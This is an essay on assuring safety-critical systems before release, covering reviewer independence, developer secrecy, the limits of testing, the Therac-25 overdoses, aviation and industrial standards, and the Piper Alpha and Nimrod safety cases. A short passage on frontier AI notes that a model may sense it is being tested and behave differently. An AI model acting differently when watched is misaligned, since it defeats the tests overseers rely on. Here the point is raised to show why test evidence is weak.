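# Assuring high-stakes systems before release: independent review, secrecy and staged deployment

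## What it means to assure a system before release

Assurance is confidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use, justified by evidence that others can examine. It matters most for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or do comparable large-scale harm. Radiation therapy machines and airliners are clear examples. Voting machines and the most capable AI models also qualify because their failure can do large-scale harm. In each case, a person or committee has to decide whether to release the system.

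The people who decide whether to release a system have no record of how it performs in the world, which is the one kind of evidence that would settle the matter. They have only indirect evidence: analyses of what could go wrong, test results, and the opinions of people who have studied the design. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the statisticians' terms for the two errors they can make. Producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good system, and consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad one. The first error loses the developer money, but the second hurts strangers, which is a large part of why people care whose judgment the developer relied on.

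Deciding whether a system is safe enough also requires a scale. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B* sets out an unusually explicit one for airliners, in which failures with worse effects must be rarer. A "minor" failure, which slightly adds to the crew's workload, may occur about once in a thousand flight hours. The limit is about one in 100,000 per flight hour for "major" failures and about one in 10 million for "hazardous" ones. A "catastrophic" failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aeroplane, must have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The underlying rule, *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), describes a failure this rare as one that is not expected to happen to any aeroplane of the type during the type's whole service life.

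### From hazard analysis to monitoring

An invented example is a hospital pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Engineers start with hazard analysis, listing the ways the pump could hurt someone and tracing each to its possible causes. An overdose, for example, might come from a stuck valve, a software error or a nurse who typed 50 instead of 5.0. The engineers then derive requirements from the hazards, for instance that the pump must stop and sound an alarm within two seconds if the flow exceeds the set rate.

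Verification checks whether the finished pump meets its requirements, and validation checks whether it does what the ward needs. A pump can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, if nobody wrote a requirement about mistyped doses, the pump can meet its whole specification and still deliver ten times the intended dose.

Reviewers then examine the evidence, which is sometimes presented as a safety case, a written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a named use. Someone with authority decides whether to release the pumps, perhaps to a few hospitals first. The maker monitors the pumps in service, and the engineers return to the hazard analysis when reports of trouble come in.

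In practice the steps overlap. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers publishes the standard that many industries use for this work. Under IEEE (2005), checkers work in parallel with development rather than at its end, and they repeat the hazard analysis when engineers write the requirements, design the software and code it. This is partly because late corrections are expensive. How much checking a system gets depends on its "integrity level", from 1 to 4, which combines the severity of an error's consequences with the likelihood of the conditions for it.

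A committee that studied the Space Shuttle's software observed in *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* (National Academies Press) that, in practice, the scope of review often depends on the available money and the launch schedule, and that managers facing tight deadlines may cut review when they should add to it. Intermetrics, the Shuttle's review contractor, concentrated on the ascent and descent software and looked at other parts only after the programme had identified them as a pressing issue. The committee also warned against reviewing only the development process, because a team can follow every procedure and still produce a bad product.

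### Three kinds of independence

A reviewer can be free of the developer in some respects and not in others. IEEE separates three.

Technical independence means that people who did not build the system review it, forming their own understanding of the problem and using their own test tools where they can. If they must share a tool with the developer, they test the tool first, because a fault in it could hide a fault in the product. In the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, for example, one naval laboratory wrote the software and a separate one checked it, according to the National Academies Press volume.

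Managerial independence means that the reviewers answer to someone outside the project, choose what to examine, and can send their findings to management without asking the developers. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had this independence from the Shuttle programme because it reported to the centre's director.

Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the review budget. A customer can provide it by paying for a reviewer from its own funds. The Johnson safety office lacked it because part of its review money came from the Shuttle programme, which had no authority over the office but could in principle have cut that funding.

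IEEE grades five common arrangements on all three counts.

| Arrangement | Who reviews | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the firm running the whole project | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
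| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who attend the same reviews as the builders | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The grades are debatable. IEEE counts the modified form as financially independent because the lead firm sets aside a separate budget. The National Academies Press volume is less favourable, noting that reviewers in this arrangement get their direction and funding from the same organisation as the developers. A separate budget protects reviewers only if the lead firm does not cut or divert it.

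In this table, "embedded" means the developer's own employees, but in the AI disputes of 2026 an embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with access to its systems and staff. Formally, that arrangement looks more like the integrated form.

Air Force representatives told the Shuttle committee that the further a review team was from the daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. They also thought that a capable review team improved the developers' work just by being there. Internal reviewers know the system and start quickly. According to IEEE, though, regulations and standards generally require the classical form for the most critical software. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* endorses the IEEE standard, with clarifications and exceptions, for safety systems in US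 nuclear plants. The current edition of the IEEE standard (2025) also covers whole systems and hardware.

### Why developers keep evidence secret

Developers often withhold information that reviewers need. They may be protecting a trade secret, such as the source code for a control algorithm that took years to develop and gives the firm a lead over its competitors. They may be worried about security, since a description of a weak password check would help an attacker as much as a reviewer. Or they may want to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, for example by withholding a memo in which an engineer warned of a fault two years before an accident. Most people would accept secrecy for the first two reasons, but very few would say that a firm may hide a known hazard because it looks bad.

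Outsiders often cannot tell which reason for secrecy applies. A spokesman may say "proprietary" or "security" truthfully or untruthfully, and outsiders would need the withheld document to check. There may also be several reasons at once. A single list of unresolved defects may contain a trade secret, information useful to attackers and grounds for a lawsuit, and the manager who withholds it may not know which of these matters most to her. Employees who do know have often signed confidentiality agreements.

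A firm that keeps its code secret for fear of competitors or attackers should be able to accept some form of restricted access. One reviewer could read the code in a locked room under a duty of confidence, or a third party could keep a copy in escrow and release it only under agreed conditions. Competitors and attackers would learn little from either arrangement. If the firm refuses all such arrangements, fear of embarrassment or liability becomes the more likely reason for its secrecy. This isn't certain, because reviewers sometimes leak and the firm's lawyers may fear that a court will order the reviewer to hand over his notes.

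Whatever the motive, the reviewer has weaker evidence to work with. IEEE addresses a similar problem, in which a checker must assess reused or bought-in software without its underlying documents. The checker can use black-box testing, which involves feeding in inputs and comparing the outputs with those described in the user's manual. This misses any error that does not show up in the outputs. The checker can also read the developer's test results, but this again relies on the developer's word.

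### What testing can prove

Suppose a system gets through n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p per trial, and the trials are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n.

A run of 3,000 trials without a failure supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but no stronger claim. Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* pairs the rule with two questions about any report of zero events: how thoroughly did the investigators look, and how many patients did they follow, for how long? *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that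 the rule can also suggest a higher frequency than the true one, because 3/n, where n is the number of patients, is an upper limit on the rate and is high when the trial is small.

By this formula, showing that a system meets the FAA's bound of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. A single machine would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand machines running day and night would need about 340. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also find that testing would take too long, based on how long a tester would wait for the first failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the expected wait is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

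Experience in service doesn't provide enough evidence either. An aircraft type with 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would accumulate 90 million flight hours. Even without a single catastrophe in that time, the bound would be only about 1 in 30 million per hour, more than thirty times weaker than the requirement.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated a program's reliability from its improvement as developers fixed bugs. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which the program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. They fitted a curve and found that the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but that testers would need about 340,000 years on average to find the 23rd bug.

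This is why regulators do not rely on testing alone. The FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely, and uses calculated probabilities to supplement engineering judgement, rarely accepting them as sufficient by themselves. Designers arrive at very low probabilities of failure by multiplying. If two unrelated parts must fail in the same hour to cause a crash, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of a crash in any given hour is one in 10 billion. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which is fair for physical parts with separate power supplies and housings. The assumption is harder to justify for software, because a design error is in every copy from the start. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only relatively modest claims about software reliability can be scientifically justified.

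### When two reviewers miss the same flaws

The share of flaws that remains after review is the share the developer misses multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer also misses. Suppose, for illustration, that a new system has 1,000 serious flaws and the developer misses 10% of them, or 100. An independent reviewer who misses 20% of those leaves 20, or 2% of the original number. A reviewer who learned the trade from the same people as the developer, works from the same checklist and makes the same assumptions might miss 80% of them, leaving 80, or 8%.

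A reviewer's general track record may not show whether he tends to miss the same flaws as the developer. Suppose he misses 80 of the 100 hard flaws that the developer missed and 120 of the 900 that the developer caught. He has missed 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, which is the same overall miss rate as his independent colleague. The value of his review depends on how often he misses the flaws that got past the developer, and nobody knows which those are until they cause trouble.

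People tend to fail in the same places. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of them. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, a difference that was significant at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers later confirmed the result, although some critics disputed the credibility of these experiments. The experiment tested programmers, but the result probably applies to reviewers too, because they also have to reason through the hard parts of a problem.

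The assumption that errors are independent greatly affects the estimated risk. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on each output once a second, each wrong once in a million times. If the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong majority within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. Testing might not show whether the errors are independent. If each version failed about once in 100,000 hours, and two failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for a century, see no joint failure and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

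Technical independence addresses shared blind spots. Managerial and financial independence address a different problem: a reviewer may find a flaw and not report it. In the example above, if the independent reviewer finds 80 flaws but doesn't report 20 of them because the developer pays his fee, 40 flaws remain instead of 20.

### How frontier AI differs

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, fits this scheme badly. The pump's engineers wrote down what it should do before they built it, but nobody specifies in advance everything a large AI model will be able to do. Developers train the model and then test it to find out, and users may later discover abilities that the tests missed. Verification therefore has little specification to check the model against, and the hazard analysis is provisional because the list of hazards depends on abilities that nobody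 has measured yet. Some of the exposure may also come before the formal release decision, if the developer is already using the model on its own projects.

Tests are also a weaker guide for AI models. The 3/n bound assumes that a system behaves in trials as it will in use. A pump can't detect whether it is on a test bench or in a ward, but an AI model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently. If it does, 3,000 trials without a failure put a bound on its failure rate in tests but may reveal very little about its failure rate elsewhere, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

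## The Therac-25 and the demand for independent checking, 1985 to 1998

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with a beam of electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government corporation, built it, and eleven went into service in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They could not get detailed information on how AECL developed and checked the software, so they inferred some of it.

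A single treatment usually delivers about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. The doses below are estimates, partly because the same fault delivered very different amounts on different machines.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of her cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
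| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer, surgery, minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April; already terminally ill |

### What AECL relied on

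AECL had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with a French company. In both, the computer only added convenience to hardware that could work without it. The Therac-20 also had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if something was out of place. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and left out some of the hardware. One programmer wrote the code over several years, adapting it from the Therac-6 software, which dated from 1972. The program also included some Therac-20 routines.

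The Therac-20's years of safe use were poor evidence that its code was safe to reuse, because its hardware had been masking a fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it, then ran normally for months. After the Tyler accidents, he traced the blown fuses to the same bug that had caused the overdoses. The students' odd corrections at the keyboard triggered the bug, but the protective circuits kept the beam off. Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that nobody can judge software safe or unsafe apart from the system it controls, and that overconfidence in reused software is still rampant.

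AECL did little testing of the software separately from the machine. Its quality assurance manager testified that staff had done a "small amount" on a simulator and had mostly tested the machine as a whole. He told a meeting of users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but when they questioned him, he said he meant "2,700 hours of use". By the 3/n formula, even 2,700 hours of actual testing without a failure would have supported only a claim of less than one failure in 900 hours.

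AECL also carried out a safety analysis in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident through the combinations of failures that could cause it, with a probability for each. According to Leveson and Turner, the analysis "apparently excluded the software". The analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and explicitly left out any that remained. They also assumed that software does not wear out, and that computer errors come from faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

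The tree did include boxes for the computer, however. The analysts gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or four in a billion. Judging from the assumptions, these numbers covered only hardware failures, and the report gave no justification for either. At Tyler the computer did in effect select the wrong mode, because of the kind of programming error the analysts had left out.

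Before the Therac-25 went on sale, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only a "pre-market notification", in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. A regulator can make that comparison without reading any code. In July 1986, after both Tyler accidents, the FDA asked AECL for a description of its software development procedures and a documented test plan. AECL replied that no single test plan existed.

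### How fast typing caused an overdose

In electron mode, magnets spread a relatively weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam about 100 times stronger hit a target, which produced X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the machine would fire the X-ray-strength beam while the turntable was in the electron position.

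The operator at Tyler treated most patients with X-rays and often typed "x" out of habit when she meant "e". She did this on 21 March 1986, noticed, and quickly corrected it. Inside the computer, the following happened:

1. When her cursor reached the bottom line of the screen, the program marked the prescription as complete, with "x" as the mode.
2. The program loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began setting a group of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
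3. During this wait the program should have kept looking for corrections. It looked only while a certain marker was on, and a coding error turned the marker off after the first part of the wait.
4. The operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line before the eight seconds were over. Her screen showed "e". A separate part of the program read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
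5. When the magnets were ready, the program checked only whether the cursor had been to the bottom line. It had, so the program went ahead with the X-ray settings. It had no check that compared the beam settings with the turntable's position.

The operator started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain. The dose reading was far too low because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. The machine classed the problem as a minor "pause", so she pressed one key to continue, as she had often done, and the patient got a second burst. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account, lists as one of the causes that the machine did not shut down permanently after detecting that something was very wrong.

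The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident. These overdoses happened only when the operator made a particular mistake and corrected it very quickly, so the danger grew as she became faster at her job. After the March accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. After the April accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, practiced with the operator until he could reproduce it at will. An AECL engineer then tried and failed until Hager told him to type faster, so even thousands of trials could have missed the fault if the testers typed slowly.

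The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. The program checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero, and it added one to the counter on each pass. The counter could hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button at that moment, while the turntable was out of position. AECL repaired the program by making it set the counter to a fixed number instead of adding to it.

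### What AECL told the hospitals

Soon after the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later its engineers told him it could not. After the Hamilton accident, AECL wrote to four American users, asking them to check by eye that a part was correctly positioned, but did not mention that a patient had been hurt. AECL blamed the accident on a faulty switch, although its engineers never reproduced the fault, and claimed that its modifications had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

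This claim did harm at Yakima, where staff doubted that the machine could have caused a patient's striped burn, partly because of the promised improvement. They still asked AECL, which replied in February 1986 that the machine could not have caused the damage and that there had "apparently been no other instances" of similar injuries. By then AECL knew about Hamilton, and the Marietta patient had sued it three months earlier. Hager says AECL staff also told him, after the first Tyler accident, that they knew of no overdoses.

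Some of this may have been disorganisation rather than concealment. FDA investigators found that AECL had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents, so the people who answered the hospitals may not have known everything that the company knew. Either way, each hospital believed it was investigating the first accident of its kind. The law required manufacturers to report serious injuries to the FDA, but it didn't require hospitals to do so until Congress changed it in 1990.

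The users formed a group, and at its first meeting, in 1986, they complained about how little information they were getting. AECL's representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumours and had no policy to "keep things quiet". Several hospitals had added their own safety hardware, including one interlock that AECL called redundant. At the second meeting, in March 1987, the users asked for access to the source code and raised the lack of independent evaluation. Leveson and Turner report that the quality assurance manager refused to release the code and told the users that an outside assessment of it might be impossible. When he added that two experts from outside AECL had already looked at the program, he could not give their names.

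Litigation revealed little more. In one lawsuit, none of the AECL employees who testified could say anything about the programmer's education or experience. The lawyers tried to question the programmer, who had left the company in 1986, but the parties settled before they could. Leveson and Turner never learned anything about his background. Settling may well have been best for the injured patients, but it ended the only process that could have compelled an answer.

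### The repairs

In April 1986 AECL told hospitals to pull off the "up" key, which operators used for corrections, and tape over its contacts. The FDA rejected this notice because it described neither the defect nor the danger. The agency required AECL to submit a corrective action plan and sent the plan back several times for more detail.

AECL's first plan included some new hardware, but much of the plan dealt with the specific fault found at Tyler. The January 1987 overdose at Yakima occurred before AECL had installed these changes. In February the FDA had AECL tell customers to stop using the machine for routine treatment. An FDA director wrote in an internal memo that his agency could not find every way the software might fail, and that he was not convinced there were no other dangerous faults.

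The final plan of July 1987 therefore added several protections that would work even if the software was wrong. A separate circuit would cut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, and a sensor would show the turntable's exact position. Operators would have to re-enter the whole prescription after problems with the dose. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic had recommended the turntable sensor in September 1985, and the Canadian regulator had asked for it that November. AECL agreed to it in February 1987, after three more people had received fatal overdoses.

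The FDA also made its approval conditional on an independent safety analysis. AECL, which had refused to show hospitals its code, hired an outside consultant to inspect the parts that controlled the most dangerous functions. For two of these functions, beam scanning and energy selection, the consultant found no improper behaviour but could not be highly confident, because the code was complicated and time was short. AECL then fitted hardware interlocks for both. I think prompting this change, by admitting how little a code review could establish, was the most useful thing an independent reviewer did in the whole affair.

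J.A. Rawlinson, a physicist at the Ontario Cancer Institute, wanted this kind of review to happen earlier. According to Leveson and Turner, he observed in 1987 that few hospital physicists had the time or resources to assess a new machine's whole safety design. He suggested that an independent panel analyse each new type of accelerator before its first use in a jurisdiction.

### How standards grade independence

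Standards bodies in other industries were already deciding how much independence to require based on how bad a failure would be. In aviation, the main document was DO-178B, which the American standards body RTCA published in 1992 and replaced with DO-178C in 2011. It assigned software to a level according to the worst failure the software could contribute to, and listed objectives for each level, some of which the developer had to meet "with independence".

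| Level | Worst failure | DO-178B objectives | With independence | DO-178C objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 25 | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 14 | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 57 | 2 | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 2 | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For verification, "with independence" means that someone other than an item's developer checks it, or that a tool does an equivalent job. That person can be a colleague at the same company. In DO-178B, the two objectives that require independence at levels C and D concern quality assurance, which is mostly about whether the team followed its plans and standards.

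IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems that the International Electrotechnical Commission began publishing in 1998, sets a minimum level of independence for the people who assess whether a system is safe. The minimum depends on the system's safety integrity level (SIL), a measure of how dependable the system has to be.

| Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
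|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A separate person |
| SIL 2 | A separate person, or a separate department in harder cases |
| SIL 3 | A separate department, or a separate organisation in harder cases |
| SIL 4 | A separate organisation |

Cases are harder when the design is new or complex, or when the developer has little experience with anything similar. A separate organisation must have its own management and other resources, but a large company may be able to use an internal unit that meets this requirement. Neither standard requires someone other than the developer to pay for the check, so a reviewer can satisfy both and still lack financial independence.

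Leveson raises the more basic objection that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, while nearly all standards for safety-critical software concentrate on whether the code meets its requirements. An independent checker who compares code with flawed requirements will approve it if it meets them. She also notes that commercial companies often supply much of the input to standards, which creates conflicts of interest, and that firms may do no more than a standard requires. The Therac-25 is unusual by her own account, since its faults were largely in the code, where a good independent check had a better chance of finding them.

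### Whether separate teams make separate mistakes

None of these grades guarantees that the second person will make different mistakes from the first. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programmers who work separately make different mistakes. They studied N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and a computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. Some engineers hoped this would produce very reliable systems from fairly ordinary programs.

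Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a heavily tested reference program.

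Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on some inputs as many as eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the average rate of 0.07%, the probability of eight failing together even once in a million tests would have been less than one in a trillion. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, they gave "surprisingly similar" answers.

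Combining separate programs still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that groups of three programs had an average failure rate of 0.004%, about one-seventeenth of the rate for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been more than twenty times lower still.

The critics were mainly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual process with classroom programmers, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own later study of six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

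Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates, although they conceded that one of those experiments may have used unusually difficult inputs. They also pointed out that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently. The critics' study had not reported the analysis needed to test this.

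The best evidence on this dispute is a later experiment led by NASA, which tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. The group, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This makes it hard to blame the original result on careless students. The experiment doesn't show how strongly errors are correlated in professional teams, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for the problem they studied. They also cited an experiment in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together, and suggested that people who write tests may overlook the same things as people who write programs.

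N-version programming used to be limited mostly to safety-critical systems because each extra version cost about as much as the first. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. If the same model writes every version, there is even less reason to expect independent mistakes than there was with 27 students at two universities.

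## Written safety cases and the people who review them, 1988 to 2026

Standards such as DO-178B specify which checks a developer must carry out and who may do them. After a fire on an oil platform in 1988, Britain began to go further by asking offshore operators for a written argument that their own installation was safe, which a regulator could reject.

Occidental Petroleum ran the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers took a safety valve off one of two pumps and closed the open pipe with a metal plate. When the other pump stopped that evening, the night shift started the first one without knowing its valve was missing. Light liquid fuel leaked past the plate and exploded. The platform's internal walls could hold back a fire but not an explosion. The crew had switched the fire pumps to manual control to protect divers in the water, and nobody could reach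 the pumps to start them. The fire then burst pipelines that carried gas to and from other platforms. The disaster killed 167 people.

The night shift on Piper Alpha should have learned about the valve through the permit system. A government inspector had visited the month before and had not noticed how badly that system worked. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that many of the regulations prescribed particular solutions instead of objectives. He thought such rules went out of date and could lead operators to care more about compliance than safety. An operator could install all the required equipment without working out how a gas leak, a weak wall and a switched-off fire pump might combine.

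Cullen recommended that each operator identify the major hazards of its own installation and show that it had controlled them, including how the crew would shelter and escape. Britain already required similar documents from large chemical plants on land. Under regulations made in 1992, an operator had to submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, and could not run the installation until the regulator accepted the safety case. Operators still had to follow rules, but they now also had to explain why following them was enough. Later versions of the regulations have kept this requirement.

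### How a safety case fits together

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the arguments in safety cases as structured and defensible. For example, suppose the maker of the invented hospital pump claims that, on adult wards, it will give a serious overdose in fewer than 10 of every million infusions. Three smaller claims support this one.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Objection a reviewer should raise |
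|---|---|---|---|
| Serious overdoses have only two causes: a machine fault or a mistyped dose | A three-day workshop with engineers and two nurses | The people present knew how wards use pumps | Nobody from the pharmacy or the night shift came. What would they have added? |
| Machine faults cause at most 1 overdose per million infusions | The old model ran too fast once in 1,000 infusions. The new safety stop worked in all of 3,000 bench trials | Whatever makes the pump run too fast leaves the safety stop working | Do the pump and the stop rely on the same flow sensor? |
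| Mistyped doses cause at most 7.5 overdoses per million infusions | Nurses type a tenfold dose once in 10,000 infusions. All 40 nurses in a simulation noticed the warning | Nurses on a ward behave as they did in the simulation | How many false warnings will a nurse see before the real one? |

The maker gets the second figure by multiplying. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 trials without a failure suggest that the stop fails less than once in 1,000 times, and a thousandth of a thousandth is one in a million. For the third figure, with no misses among 40 nurses, the miss rate could still be as high as 3/40, or 7.5%, and 7.5% of one in 10,000 is 7.5 in a million. The total is 8.5 in a million, under the limit.

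Now suppose the reviewer learns that a faulty flow sensor causes one in ten episodes of the pump running too fast, and that the safety stop reads the same sensor. The stop will miss those episodes, so the pump will overdose 100 patients per million, ten times the limit, even though all the evidence in the table is still true. If nurses on a busy ward ignore half of the warnings, mistyped doses alone will cause 50 overdoses per million.

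The reviewer should also question the step to the top claim. At the limit, a hospital that gives 50,000 infusions a year could expect a serious overdose every two years, and someone has to explain why that is acceptable. The argument covers only adult wards. A children's ward would need a new one, because a dose harmless to an adult might kill a baby.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force had flown the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, an exposed hot pipe had ignited leaked fuel. The fire broke out in an area that the crew could not reach and that had no fire protection, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture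 and priorities*. XV230 had flown with this danger for years, and the Nimrod had a finished safety case.

After RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 crashed in 2006, the government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to find out who was responsible. It also wanted him to examine how people compile safety cases in general, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

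The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, according to the review's executive summary, available as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence research company, was the independent adviser.

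Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague note calling for further work. At the handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was unresolved. QinetiQ sent someone who was inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, then supported BAE Systems' work without having read the reports.

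The project team rated the outstanding hazards itself. It classed H73, the risk of fire from the aircraft's hot-air ducts, as "tolerable", and this hazard destroyed XV230. In November 2004, before the team had finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

*The Nimrod Review* called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and put substantial responsibility on BAE Systems and a share on QinetiQ. It also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. The Therac-25's makers had made a similar mistake when they trusted old code because it had been in use for years.

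QinetiQ was a separate company working for the ministry, not for the manufacturer whose work it was checking. By the IEEE's grades, this comes close to the classical form, the most independent of the five. But independence only removes some of a reviewer's reasons to keep quiet about a problem, and QinetiQ had not done the reading that might have revealed one. About seven in ten hazards were unresolved, so even a quick look through the reports would probably have raised questions.

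### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted much shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed six principles with the acronym SHAPED, which Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists as succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. He included "home-grown" because contractors had been paid to write safety cases for aircraft that other people operated and maintained. Officers who have to sign for a hazard are more likely to understand it if their own staff wrote the analysis.

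He also recommended changing who decides whether military aircraft are safe. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement he made that December, Haddon-Cave (2009) singled out a new independent airworthiness authority under a senior officer and a new structure of "duty holders", the people who answer for the safety of flying. He also welcomed a new system for investigating military air accidents. Before these changes, the ministry had owned the aircraft, flown them and judged whether they were safe, and no separate authority was strong enough to overrule a project team.

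The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, 62 in full and 18 in principle, according to UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). One of the four it rejected was to rename safety cases "risk cases". Haddon-Cave had hoped the new name would make people look for danger instead of collecting proof that there was none. The Military Aviation Authority opened in April 2010.

### Whether the method invites the wrong answer

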